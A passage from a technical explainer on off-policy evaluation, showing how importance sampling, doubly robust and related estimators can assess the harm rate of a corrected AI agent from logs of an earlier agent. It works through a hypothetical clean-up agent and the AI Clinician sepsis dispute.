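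An evaluator can instead fit a model to estimate the probabilities of the logged agent's choices. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that better-calibrated estimates can improve importance sampling. Errors in the estimates multiply from job to job. If the evaluator puts the clean-up agent's checking rate at 18% instead of 20%, every matching run gets 1.11 times its proper weight after one job and 2.9 times after ten. Self-normalising removes this error because all matching runs share it, but it wouldn't remove an error that affects only the runs with damage.

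### A stable estimate that rests on one run

Self-normalised estimates always look reasonable, which is dangerous on long runs. If one run's weight is far larger than all the others combined, its share of the total is close to 1, and the estimate Ĥ nearly equals that run's outcome. The usual standard error, the square root of Σ(share² × (Y − Ĥ)²), is then close to zero, because Y − Ĥ is tiny for the dominant run and the other runs' shares are tiny.

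A log of 44 million ten-job runs contains one matching run on average. The true share of ten-job runs with any harm is 25%, but if the log contains exactly one match, the self-normalised estimate is 0% about three times out of four and 100% otherwise, with a standard error of zero in both cases. *Bootstrapping*, which redraws the log at random, doesn't reveal the problem either, because every new log that includes the matching run gives the same estimate and the rest give no estimate. Liu and colleagues saw self-normalised weights collapse onto a single run on their longer tasks.

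The effective sample size would reveal this failure, because it would be 1, but it can't reveal that an important run is missing from the log. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis that fits agents well, the corrected agent spends half its runs on one path that the logged agent takes once in a million runs, and the two are otherwise alike. A log of 10,000 runs will almost certainly not contain that path. Every run in the log has a weight of about 0.5, so the weights are even after self-normalising and the effective sample size is the full 10,000, even though the estimate leaves out half of what the corrected agent does.

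An evaluator who checks the weights before dividing can still see one sign of the problem, because ordinary weights should average 1 and here they average 0.5. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's expected share of the total instead, with 1% as a possible threshold. They concede that this check fails on their own example, though they expect it to work in many natural cases. They criticize much more strongly the common practice of trusting the estimated variance of ordinary weights. In the example with 50% and 70%, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

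### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns the treatment of sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient responds. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy to choose the doses. They sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and had the policy choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours for up to 72 hours, or up to 18 decisions. A patient's survival scored +100 and death −100.

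The team built 500 candidate policies from the records of a Boston hospital and used self-normalised importance sampling to pick the one with the best lower confidence limit. The median estimate on 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The team concluded that the value of the AI's treatment was "on average reliably higher".

A policy that always picks one dose gives zero weight to every patient whose doctor ever chose differently. To avoid this, the team evaluated a softened version that followed the AI's choice 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the remaining 24 options. If the split is equal, a single departure from the AI's choice makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than if the doctor had given an equally common dose that matched. Softening keeps every patient in the calculation, but most of them have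 almost no influence.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who include three of the AI Clinician's five authors, examined this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar policy on the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 doses. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with an average of 13. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose for the patient's state matched only 167 patients. The team used these counts as effective sample sizes, and the usual formula never gives a higher number.

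With so few patients, one self-normalised method ranked a policy of never giving either drug above every other policy. Only patients who received neither drug counted towards that estimate, and they were mostly at low risk. The weights can correct for this only if the data include very sick patients who received neither drug, each of whom would get a very large weight. Doctors rarely leave such patients without either drug, so the data may contain none.

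Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, also found that giving no drugs scored higher than what the doctors had done in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models. They argued that the deaths of the sickest patients count against the doctors but hardly count against a policy that departs from the doctors' choices in those cases. This advantage would disappear with correct weights and enough data. It can persist in a small effective sample, and searching 500 candidates for the highest estimate will tend to select policies that benefit from it.

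Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. Their version scored well, yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This evidence is weaker because it concerns a single patient, and because they studied a sicker group and used hourly decisions.

The AI Clinician paper's second argument was a graph showing that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three showed the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends small doses will appear to match what doctors gave the patients who survived.

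In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, published in the same journal as the AI Clinician, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advised readers to ask how many patients' treatment agreed with the proposed policy. They concluded that such data are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. None of this proves that the AI Clinician's doses were worse than the doctors'. If the share of usable patients was the same as in the Boston test, about 500 of the 79,073 admissions would have been usable. That could be enough for a narrow confidence interval, but most of those patients would have had short stays, and the policy was also meant for patients who needed days of changing treatment.

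## What does a doubly robust estimator add?

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the outcome model from g-computation with the weights from importance sampling. Its answer is right on average if either one is right, whereas g-computation alone needs the right model and importance sampling alone needs the right weights. It starts with the model's prediction for the corrected agent, then uses reweighted logged runs to estimate how far off that prediction is. Robins and other statisticians developed the idea in the 1990s. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended an estimator for single decisions to whole runs.

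### One decision

This example covers only the second decision of the clean-up job, in 1,000 systems that are already damaged. Suppose an outcome model estimates the chance of harm after asking a person at 30%, when it is really 10%. The corrected agent always asks, so the model predicts 300 harmful runs.

The log contains evidence against this. The logged agent asked in 500 of the 1,000 systems. The model predicted that 150 of those runs would end in harm, but only 50 did. Each of these runs has a weight of 2 because the logged agent asked half the time, so the 100 excess predicted harms count as 200. Subtracting 200 from 300 leaves 100 harmful runs, or 10%.

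In general, the estimate is the average over logged runs of

V̂(h) + w × [Y − Q̂(h, a)],

where Q̂ is the outcome model's prediction and V̂ is its average over the corrected agent's choices, as in fitted Q-evaluation.

The proof of double robustness takes a few lines. Let w and Q be the true weight and the true chance of harm, and let ŵ and Q̂ be the evaluator's versions. Weighting the logged actions by w gives the corrected agent's mix of actions, so V̂ averages E_log[w × Q̂], and the true harm rate is H = E_log[w × Q]. The error of the estimate is therefore

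E_log[w × Q̂ + ŵ × (Q − Q̂)] − E_log[w × Q] = E_log[(ŵ − w) × (Q − Q̂)].

The product of the weight error and the outcome model error is zero if either the weights or the model is right, and small if both are slightly wrong. If every weight is 10% too high and the model is off by 2 percentage points everywhere, the estimate is off by only 0.2 points.

### Many decisions

Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every decision, starting from the last. With ρ_t for the ratio π_cor(a_t | h_t) ÷ π_log(a_t | h_t) and y_t for any harm at step t, the estimate from step t onwards is

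D_t = V̂_t(h_t) + ρ_t × [y_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂_t(h_t, a_t)],

with D = 0 after the end of the run. The final estimate is the average of D_1.

The proof also works backwards through the decisions. If the ratios are right, ρ_t × Q̂_t equals V̂_t on average, so the model's predictions cancel and only the reweighted harm remains. If the outcome model is right, the term in brackets is zero on average at the last decision, then at the one before it, and so on, whatever the ratios are.

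The clean-up job has two decisions and harm only at the end, so the formula becomes

D_1 = V̂_1 + ρ_1 × [V̂_2(S) − Q̂_1] + ρ_1ρ_2 × [Y − Q̂_2].

With the faulty 30% prediction, g-computation gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%, or 48 harmful runs in 1,000. The first bracket averages zero because the evaluator fitted Q̂_1 to the same second-stage predictions. For the second bracket, the log has 10 runs per 1,000 in which the agent checked, found damage and asked. The model predicts 3 harms among these runs, but on average there is 1. Multiplying the difference of −2 by its weight of 10 lowers the estimate by 20, from 48 to 28 harmful runs in 1,000.

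Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the evaluator believes the logged agent checks 40% of the time when it actually checks 20% of the time. This halves every weight, so importance sampling gives 1.4%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 2.8% because predicted and observed harms agree on average, so the weighted correction averages zero.

| What the evaluator gets wrong | G-computation | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
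|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Harm after asking (30%, not 10%) | **4.8%** | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Logged checking rate (40%, not 20%) | 2.8% | **1.4%** | 2.8% |
| Both | **4.8%** | **1.4%** | **3.8%** |

With both errors, the doubly robust estimate happens to be the closest of the three, but that isn't guaranteed. If the evaluator believes that the logged agent checks only 5% of the time, the weights are four times too large. The correction then removes 8 points instead of 2, and the estimate is −3.2%, which is farther from the true value than the estimate from g-computation alone.

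### Hidden causes and missing actions

A doubly robust estimator cannot correct the model's predictions for cases missing from the log. If the logged agent never asked in a damaged system, the estimate for that case is just the model's prediction.

A hidden common cause usually biases both the outcome model and the weights. In the variant with an unlogged alarm, both give 3.1% when the evaluator fits them to the log, so combining them also gives 3.1%. The evaluator can correct this if the software recorded the probability with which the agent chose each action, even though it didn't record the alarm. The agent asks with probability 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 without one, so the true weights are 6.25 and 25. Per 1,000 runs, the model's 13% prediction is too low by 0.16 harms in the alarm cases and too high by 0.16 in the others. The correction is 0.16 × 6.25 − 0.16 × 25 = −3, which brings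 the estimate from 31 harms to the correct 28. This works because the corrected agent doesn't use the alarm. Recording one probability per action takes little storage and can make an accurate estimate possible when the full input is missing.

### Why rare harms stay noisy

Jiang and Li assume that the evaluator knows the weights, so their main interest was precision. A good outcome model explains part of the variation between runs, and the weights multiply only the unexplained part. For a rare yes-or-no harm, though, even a good model leaves almost all of the variation unexplained.

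| Estimator | Variance per clean-up run |
|---|---|
| Live runs of the corrected agent | 0.027 |
| Doubly robust, perfect models | 0.191 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.194 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.199 |
| Doubly robust, 30% prediction | 0.212 |

A perfect model gives the probability of harm in damaged systems where the agent asks, which is 10%, but it can't predict which of those systems will have harm. In a harmful run the bracket is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and multiplying by the weight of 10 gives 9. This randomness in the outcome contributes 0.188 of the 0.191, and uncertainty about whether a check leaves damage contributes the other 0.003. With the faulty model, the estimate is even noisier than the one from ordinary importance sampling.

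The gain is also small for longer runs. For ten clean-up jobs in a row, per-decision weights need 245 million logged runs, and a doubly robust estimator with perfect models would still need 231 million. Jiang and Li prove that without further knowledge of the environment, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than a doubly robust one with a perfect outcome model.

The gain is larger when the outcome is predictable. If the cost when the agent asks were always exactly $1,000 for a damaged system and $200 for a sound one, a perfect outcome model would cut the variance by about three quarters. Jiang and Li's experiments fit this pattern. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, the chosen actions fully determine the car's movements, and the doubly robust estimator beat importance sampling for all four policies they tried. In a sailing task with random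 outcomes, self-normalised weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

G-computation can be much more precise than a doubly robust estimator if its assumptions are true. With 10,000 clean-up runs, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, while g-computation has one of 0.19 when it assumes that checking matters only through the system's state. The doubly robust estimator would need more than five times as many runs to match that precision.

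An evaluator can also test the outcome model without weights, by comparing its predictions with the logged outcomes. In a log of 1,000 runs, the doubly robust estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, too wide to rule out the faulty model's estimate of 4.8%. But the agent asked in a damaged system in about 210 of those runs, and about 21 of these ended in harm. The faulty model predicts 63, a large enough difference to show that it is wrong.

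### Keeping the model away from its own test

The correction works only if the model's errors on the logged runs resemble its errors in general. A flexible model can memorise the runs it was trained on. If it reproduces every logged outcome exactly, each Y − Q̂ is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the same as the g-computation estimate.

Jiang and Li therefore split the log in half. They fit the outcome model on one half and compute the corrections on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Statisticians call this *cross-fitting*, and it also works with more than two parts. An evaluator must keep related runs, such as all the jobs on one server, in the same part. Otherwise the model could learn that server's peculiarities from some jobs and appear to predict the others well.

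Cross-fitting makes machine learning safer here than in plain g-computation, where McGrath and colleagues doubted that it would help. Suppose the errors of the outcome model and of the estimated weights both shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of runs. That is slow, since halving an error takes 16 times as much data, but the product of the two errors shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), the same rate as ordinary chance error. With 10,000 runs, two errors of about 1/10 multiply to about 1/100. If either error shrinks more slowly, the other has to shrink faster to compensate.

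### Targeted maximum likelihood

The ordinary doubly robust formula can return an impossible answer such as −3.2%. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation* avoids this by adjusting the outcome model instead of adding a correction afterwards. For repeated decisions, it adds one step to fitted Q-evaluation. After fitting the model for a decision, the evaluator shifts the log-odds of all the model's predictions by the same amount. The evaluator chooses this amount so that, in the log weighted up to that decision, the average prediction matches the average of the values the model is meant to predict. The evaluator then fits the model for the previous decision to the shifted predictions.

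In the clean-up job, the faulty model predicts 30% harm in damaged systems and 2% in sound ones. The shift changes these to about 18.4% and 1.06%. Neither figure is right for its state, but their average for the corrected agent is 0.1 × 18.4% + 0.9 × 1.06% = 2.8%. The method "targets" only the average that the evaluator wants, so the adjusted predictions should not be read as estimates for particular situations.

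The result always lies between 0% and 100%. It stays at 2.8% even if the evaluator is wrong about the logged checking rate, because that mistake multiplies all the relevant weights by the same factor and leaves the shift unchanged. A mistake about how often the agent asks would not cancel in this way. Targeting also does not remove random variation in the outcome, so in large logs the method is about as precise as the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

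### Mixing the model and the weights

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, self-normalised the weights in the doubly robust formula. This made the estimates much more accurate in their tests, where no other estimator based on importance weights did better. But the outcome model alone was more accurate when it was correct, sometimes with a tenth of the mean squared error. When the model could not represent the environment, its error stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the weighted doubly robust error kept falling.

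Their second method, MAGIC, uses weights for the first few decisions of a run and the model for the rest, and blends the estimates from several such switching points. In a test where hidden information mattered only early in each run, MAGIC beat both the model and the weighted estimator. The blend depends on an estimate of the model's bias, which is deliberately kept low when data are scarce. This reduces the average error, but it also means that a small log with few harmful runs will do little to correct an overoptimistic model.

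Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, fit the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the model's prediction error. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, combine a set of estimators because it is still unclear which one suits a given task.

### Contests between estimators

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with runs of 2 to 1,000 steps. The study found each policy's true value by running the policy 10,000 times, and counted how often each method's error was within 10% of the lowest error.

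| Method | Near the best | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% | Badly wrong outcome model |
| Fitted Q-evaluation alone | 23.7% | Random environment, very different policies |
| Self-normalised per-decision weights | 4.7% | Short runs, similar policies |

No method was consistently best. Doubly robust methods did better when the model lacked important information or when data were plentiful. Simple outcome models often did better when data were scarce, outcomes were random or action probabilities were poorly estimated. An evaluator of rare harms may face all three of these conditions. Farajtabar and colleagues' way of fitting the model performed worse as the policies diverged, because it also uses the weights. In the 1,000-step racing game Enduro, no method based only on an outcome model clearly beat the plain average of the logged runs, which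 ignores the new policy.

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested eight estimators on simulated robots and mazes in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, with up to 96 policies per task. On the tasks with the most favourable data, the doubly robust estimator had the third-smallest errors, but came fifth at ranking the policies and sixth at picking the best one. A learned simulator came first on all three measures. On the tasks with less suitable data, the doubly robust estimator ranked policies better than the outcome model inside it, although that model had the smallest errors of any estimator. The researchers had to estimate the probabilities of the logged actions, which puts any method that uses weights at a disadvantage.

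Fu and colleagues also found that where one version of fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. When evaluating harm, overestimating value is worse than underestimating it, because the most dangerous agents would look safer than they are.

### Language models

A more recent test used text. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had five configurations of Llama models each answer 4,961 user requests. GPT-5 graded every response, and they treated its grades as the truth. A much cheaper model also scored every response, and they used a sample of GPT-5's grades to convert the cheaper model's scores to GPT-5's scale. They then measured how often each estimator put two configurations in the right order, averaged over different sample sizes.

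| Estimator | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| New responses with converted scores, no weights | 94.4% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 94.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 79.1% |
| Smoothed weights alone | 46.5% |
| Self-normalised weights alone | 37.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimator to win, but the weights only added noise. For the configurations that differed from the logged one, smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%. Rankings from the weights alone were still useless, because the logged model rarely wrote the kind of response that the other configurations typically would. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. One configuration was an exact copy of the logged model, so its weights should all have been equal and its effective sample size should have been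 100%, but it was only 26%.

The winning estimator used new responses from the models under test, which an evaluator with only a log doesn't have. Generating a new response to a recorded request is safe and inexpensive, but for an agent this would only be static replay, which doesn't show how the environment would have responded. The contest therefore isn't evidence that an outcome model beats a doubly robust estimator on agents' logs.

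The winner's confidence intervals used another kind of doubly robust correction. It takes the average converted score and adds the average difference between GPT-5's grades and the converted scores in the graded sample. The "action" here is grading a response. The evaluator chooses which responses to grade at random with a known probability, so the weights don't have to be estimated. Intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. An evaluator could use the same method when a cheap model labels runs as harmful or harmless and people check a random 5% of all runs.

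The comparison also shows how an outcome model can fail on an unfamiliar agent. One configuration gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the converted scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grading a small sample of its answers revealed the problem. Landesberg and Narayan recommend grading 50 to 200 answers for every new policy.

Xiang and colleagues match the old model's human-graded responses to the new model's ungraded ones by similarity of meaning, without using probabilities, and use the matches to correct an automatic grader's errors. They report that this worked better than the methods they compared it with. The approach depends on similar texts having similar grading errors, which seems reasonable for essays but riskier for commands, where the command to delete a test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the production database. For agents that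 take many steps, Liu and colleagues conclude that doubly robust methods only partly solve the problem, because the histories of two agents can become so different.

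## Can estimates from logs be kept usable on long runs?

Even with perfect models, a doubly robust estimator needs 231 million logged runs to estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, how many of ten consecutive clean-up jobs are harmful. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach. This minimum shows whether a better estimator is possible or the log contains too little information for any method, and it depends on how much of the past can still influence the future.

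### A limit on every estimator

Let w_{1:t} be the product of the first t importance ratios, y_t the harm at step t, and V_t the harm to expect from the corrected agent from step t onwards. If anything in a run's history may affect what comes next, the lowest achievable variance per logged run is

Var(V_1) + Σ_t E_log[w_{1:t}² × Var(y_t + V_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)].

The last factor is the noise that no outcome model can predict.

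A short calculation gives the rate of growth. Averaging w² over the logged agent's runs is the same as averaging w over the corrected agent's runs, and the average of a positive quantity is never smaller than the exponential of its average logarithm. Therefore

E_log[w² × noise] = E_cor[w × noise] ≥ exp(E_cor[ln w] + E_cor[ln noise]).

E_cor[ln w] is the divergence D, which also determines how many runs importance sampling needs. If each decision adds at least c nats to D and the outcomes stay somewhat random, the bound grows at least as fast as e^(cT), where T is the number of decisions.

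Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule concerns importance sampling, but this bound applies to all *regular* estimators. An estimator is regular if its errors hardly change when the true process changes by an amount too small to detect in the data. This excludes, for example, an estimator that always answers 2.8%, which has no variance and happens to be right for the clean-up job. A similar limit applies to the worst error of irregular estimators across nearby processes. Knowing the logged agent's exact probabilities removes one source of bias but doesn't lower the bound.

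The growth is exponential only if the two agents keep differing throughout the run. A software guard that intercepts only delete commands affects few decisions, so D stays small however long the run is. Retraining a model changes the probability of almost every action, and over a long run the small differences add up, as they did for Zhu and colleagues. A guard is therefore much easier than a retrained model to evaluate from an old log.

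### What a compact state is worth

In a *Markov decision process*, a short description of the present, the *state*, contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The bound then keeps its form, but the product w_{1:t} gives way to a ratio of frequencies,

m_t = p_cor(s_t, a_t) ÷ p_log(s_t, a_t),

which compares how often the two agents are in state s_t and take action a_t at that step. If m_t never exceeds a fixed limit, the bound grows at most with the square of the number of decisions.

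For the ten clean-up jobs, the bounds are:

| What may affect the future | Lowest variance per run | Runs for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything since the first job | 2.3 million | 231 million |
| Everything since the current job began | 1.91 | 191 |
| Only the system's present state and the next actions | 0.38 | 38 |
| Live runs of the corrected agent | 0.27 | 27 |

The first three rows describe the same jobs and the same log. Each job in the example starts afresh, but an evaluator who won't assume this needs an estimator that would work even if it were false, and that takes 231 million runs. The bounds hold for large logs, so the smaller numbers are only rough guides.

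In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), Kallus and Uehara extend the analysis to endless runs. If the process has a compact state and its rules don't change over time, the squared error shrinks as the total number of logged steps grows, not just the number of runs. One long run can then be enough, so 380 clean-up jobs in a single run would be about as informative as 38 runs of ten. The process must also *mix*, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades over time, and the logged agent must visit the states that the corrected agent would visit.

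If the rules change over time, a milder version of the problem remains, because the state ratios can grow. Without a compact state, even giving later harms less weight may not help. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, an average divergence of about 0.02 nats per decision is enough to make the bound infinite.

### An agent that rereads its whole context

A language-model agent rereads its context before every action, so its choice at step 300 may depend on a sentence from step 2. The compact-state bound applies only when both agents choose actions based only on the current state, so it doesn't apply to such an agent, even if the server has a simple state.

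An evaluator could call the entire context the state, which technically satisfies the definition. But two runs reach the same context only if all their earlier observations and actions were identical. The environment's probabilities cancel as they do in importance sampling, which leaves

p_cor(h_t, a_t) ÷ p_log(h_t, a_t) = w_{1:t}.

The exponential bound returns unchanged. A state saves data only when many different histories lead to it.

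The context also grows with every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the evaluator can't treat one long run as many comparable pieces. This changes if the software clears the context after each job, because the state at the start of a job is then just the server's condition plus any notes the agent has kept. Mixing can still fail because some harm is permanent. If the agent deletes the production database in job 12, the rest of the run contains little information about the jobs a more careful agent would have faced.

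Hu and Wager study an intermediate case, in which part of the state is hidden but the influence of the past fades over time. Their method weights each harm using only the last k decisions. In a single clean-up job, k = 1 makes the same error as replaying the second decision and gives 5.36%, while k = 2 gives the correct 2.8%. A larger k reduces the bias but increases the variance. With the best k, the error shrinks as a power of the amount of data, and they prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate under their assumptions alone.

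That power can be very small. An ordinary average needs four times as much data to halve its error. For a series of jobs that each have the clean-up job's mean squared weight of 6, a rough calculation gives about 14 times as much data if the influence of old actions fades by a factor of e with each job, and about 2,000 times as much if the same fading takes five jobs. Hu and Wager also assume that both agents act on the current observation alone, so an agent with a long memory may be harder still to evaluate.

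### Weighting states instead of action sequences

State-frequency ratios are useful for estimation as well as for theory. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with agents that move around a circle. Suppose the logged agent goes clockwise 80% of the time and the new agent goes counterclockwise 80% of the time. Over 20 steps, the mean squared weight of a whole sequence is about 17 billion. In the long run, though, each agent spends equal time at every point on the circle, so the state-frequency ratio is 1 and the evaluator can weight each step by its action ratio alone. The mean squared weight of a step is then 3.25, however long the run.

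The corrected agent has never run, so the evaluator has to use the log to estimate how often it would reach each state. Of 1,000 logged clean-up runs, 420 lead to a damaged system. The logged agent checked in 20 of these, which each have a weight of 5, and skipped the check in the other 400, which each have a weight of 0. The average weight across all 420 is 100 ÷ 420 = 0.24, which equals the corrected agent's damage rate divided by the logged agent's (10% ÷ 42%). For the 580 runs that lead to a sound system, the average is 900 ÷ 580 = 1.55.

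Multiplying by the ratio for the second decision gives a weight of 0.48 when the agent asks about damage and 1.72 when it continues in a sound system. The estimate is

0.21 × 0.48 × 0.10 + 0.522 × 1.72 × 0.02 = 2.8%.

This calculation uses 732 of the 1,000 runs, including many without a check, while ordinary weighting uses 172.

On longer runs, the same balance has to hold at every state, meaning that a state's weight must equal the average weight of the steps that lead into it. When there are many states, few logged steps lead to any one of them, so Liu, Tang and colleagues train one function to estimate the weights and a second to detect violations of the balance. In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, their estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy. Their estimates improved as runs got longer, whereas those from ordinary weighting got worse.

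The method's main weakness is that its estimates depend on how the state is defined. Suppose that asking a person about damage leads to harm in 10% of cases without a check, but only 5% after one, because the agent can tell the person what it found. The corrected agent's true harm rate then falls to 2.3%. An evaluator whose state records only whether the system is damaged would still estimate about 2.8%, because nearly all the logged questions came from runs without a check.

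Adding past actions to the state fixes this error but makes the weights noisier. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that the variance of state-frequency methods rises as the ratios include more history. When the ratios include the full history, the method becomes ordinary per-decision weighting.

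### Merging histories and actions

Some differences between histories have no effect on harm. Suppose an agent must read files A and B in every job, and the order makes no difference. If the logged agent reads A first 90% of the time and the new agent does so 10% of the time, the ordinary weights are 1/9 when A is first and 9 when B is first. Their mean square is 8.1 for one job and over a billion for ten. But both agents always read both files, so an evaluator who ignores the order can give every run a weight of 1.

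*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) shows when such merging is valid. The weight of a merged group is the new agent's probability of reaching it divided by the logged agent's. This ratio equals the average of the original weights within the group. If the outcome depends only on the group a complete run ends in, merging adds no bias and removes exactly the variance caused by unequal weights inside the groups.

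The method's main application is recommending a set of products. Ten products can appear in about 3.6 million orders, but the algorithm finds the probability of the set by working through its 1,024 subsets. This works only if both recommenders ignore the order of earlier choices. A language model reads its context in order and may act differently if it reads file B first, so the method doesn't apply to it. Software could show the files in alphabetical order every time, but then the evaluator would be testing a different agent.

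Evaluators can also group actions. Ozolcer and Bae treated each reply from their health coach as a choice of tool and style, instead of comparing exact texts. Grouping is safe only if the actions in a group have the same effects. An evaluator who put all Terraform commands in one group would treat creating a server and destroying it as the same action.

### Estimated probabilities and matched responses

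Replacing the logged agent's known probabilities with estimates from the log can make importance sampling more precise. If 230 of 1,000 clean-up runs happen to contain a check, the true probability of 20% gives each of them a weight of 5, for a total of 1,150. The observed rate of 23% gives each a weight of 4.35, for a total of 1,000, which matches the number of runs. Using observed rates at both decisions gives the same estimate as g-computation with a separate average for each situation, and reduces the variance per run from 0.199 to 0.191.

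Zhou and colleagues prove that, in large logs, using more history to estimate these probabilities further reduces the variance, even if the logged agent ignored that history. A doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model gains nothing because it has already reached the bound. In smaller logs, using more history can add bias, and their upper limit on this bias grows exponentially with the horizon. These results apply to particular weighting estimators, none of which removes the exponential growth in variance when the future may depend on the whole history.

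Xiang and colleagues' matching method weights the old model's human-graded responses so that, as a group, they are as close as possible in meaning to the new model's. It needs no probabilities. On a collection of human votes between chatbots, it estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator.

Closeness in meaning is a weaker requirement than overlap between exact texts, but it can take a lot of data. The part of the error that comes from the graded responses shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of graded responses and d is roughly the number of independent ways the texts vary. If d is 10, the guarantee requires 1,024 times as many graded responses to halve that error. The method also needs new responses from the model under test and covers only single replies, so for an agent it has the same limits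 as static replay.

### Asking about a smaller change

An evaluator can also keep the log and change the question. Suppose the clean-up agent checked its target 40% of the time instead of 20%, and nothing else about it changed. Harm follows 4.3% of the logged agent's runs with a check and 13.5% of those without one, so the new rate would be

0.4 × 4.3% + 0.6 × 13.5% = 9.82%.

Runs with a check get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.75, so the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.75² = 1.25. Over ten jobs it grows to about 9.3, compared with 60 million for the full correction. A log of 10,000 ten-job runs has an effective sample size of about 1,070. Even 10,000 single jobs are enough to estimate the reduction of 1.84 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.12 points.

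Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, developed a general version of this question for medicine and social science. An *incremental intervention* multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ, so a probability p becomes

q = δp ÷ (δp + 1 − p).

| Odds of checking multiplied by | Checking rate | Harm per job | Mean squared weight, one job | Ten jobs |
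|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logged agent) | 20% | 11.66% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 10.43% | 1.11 | 2.9 |
| 2.67 | 40% | 9.82% | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 71% | 6.93% | 2.65 | 17,000 |
| No limit (always checks) | 100% | 4.30% | 5 | 9.8 million |

The number of possible treatment sequences motivated Kennedy's work. A trial that randomly assigns ten yes-or-no treatments needs nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any of the 1,024 sequences below 1%. An incremental intervention doesn't require data on every sequence. It doesn't require overlap either, because a treatment probability of 0 or 1 stays the same whatever δ is. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) consider this especially useful for repeated treatments, where overlap is more likely to fail.

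Dropping the overlap condition still leaves no information about actions missing from the log. If the logged agent never checks, doubling its odds of checking leaves those odds at zero, so the estimate is the logged harm rate. The same happens at every decision of an agent that ran at temperature zero.

Long runs also remain difficult. Kim, Kennedy and Naimi (2019), in *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints*, show that incremental interventions can bring near-exponential gains in precision over fixed treatment plans as the number of decisions grows. But these gains are only relative to fixed plans, and the weights can still become very large. With 100 clean-up jobs in a run, raising the checking rate from 20% to 40% gives a mean squared weight of about 5 billion. To keep it at 9.3, the evaluator could consider raising the rate only to 26%.

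Kennedy describes such effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. An evaluator can tell from the estimate for 40% whether more checking helps, but not necessarily what the full correction would achieve. In a single clean-up job, harm falls in a straight line as the checking rate rises, so extending the line to 100% gives the correct figure of 4.3%. On a shared server, where a check in one job may prevent damage in the next, harm might not fall in a straight line.

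A company could instead release the agent that checks 40% of the time, record a new log and use it to evaluate the next increase. For an increase from 40% to 60%, the mean squared weight is only 1.17 per job. But while the agent checks 40% of the time, 982 of every 10,000 jobs still end in harm.

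## Can a simulated world stand in for the real one?

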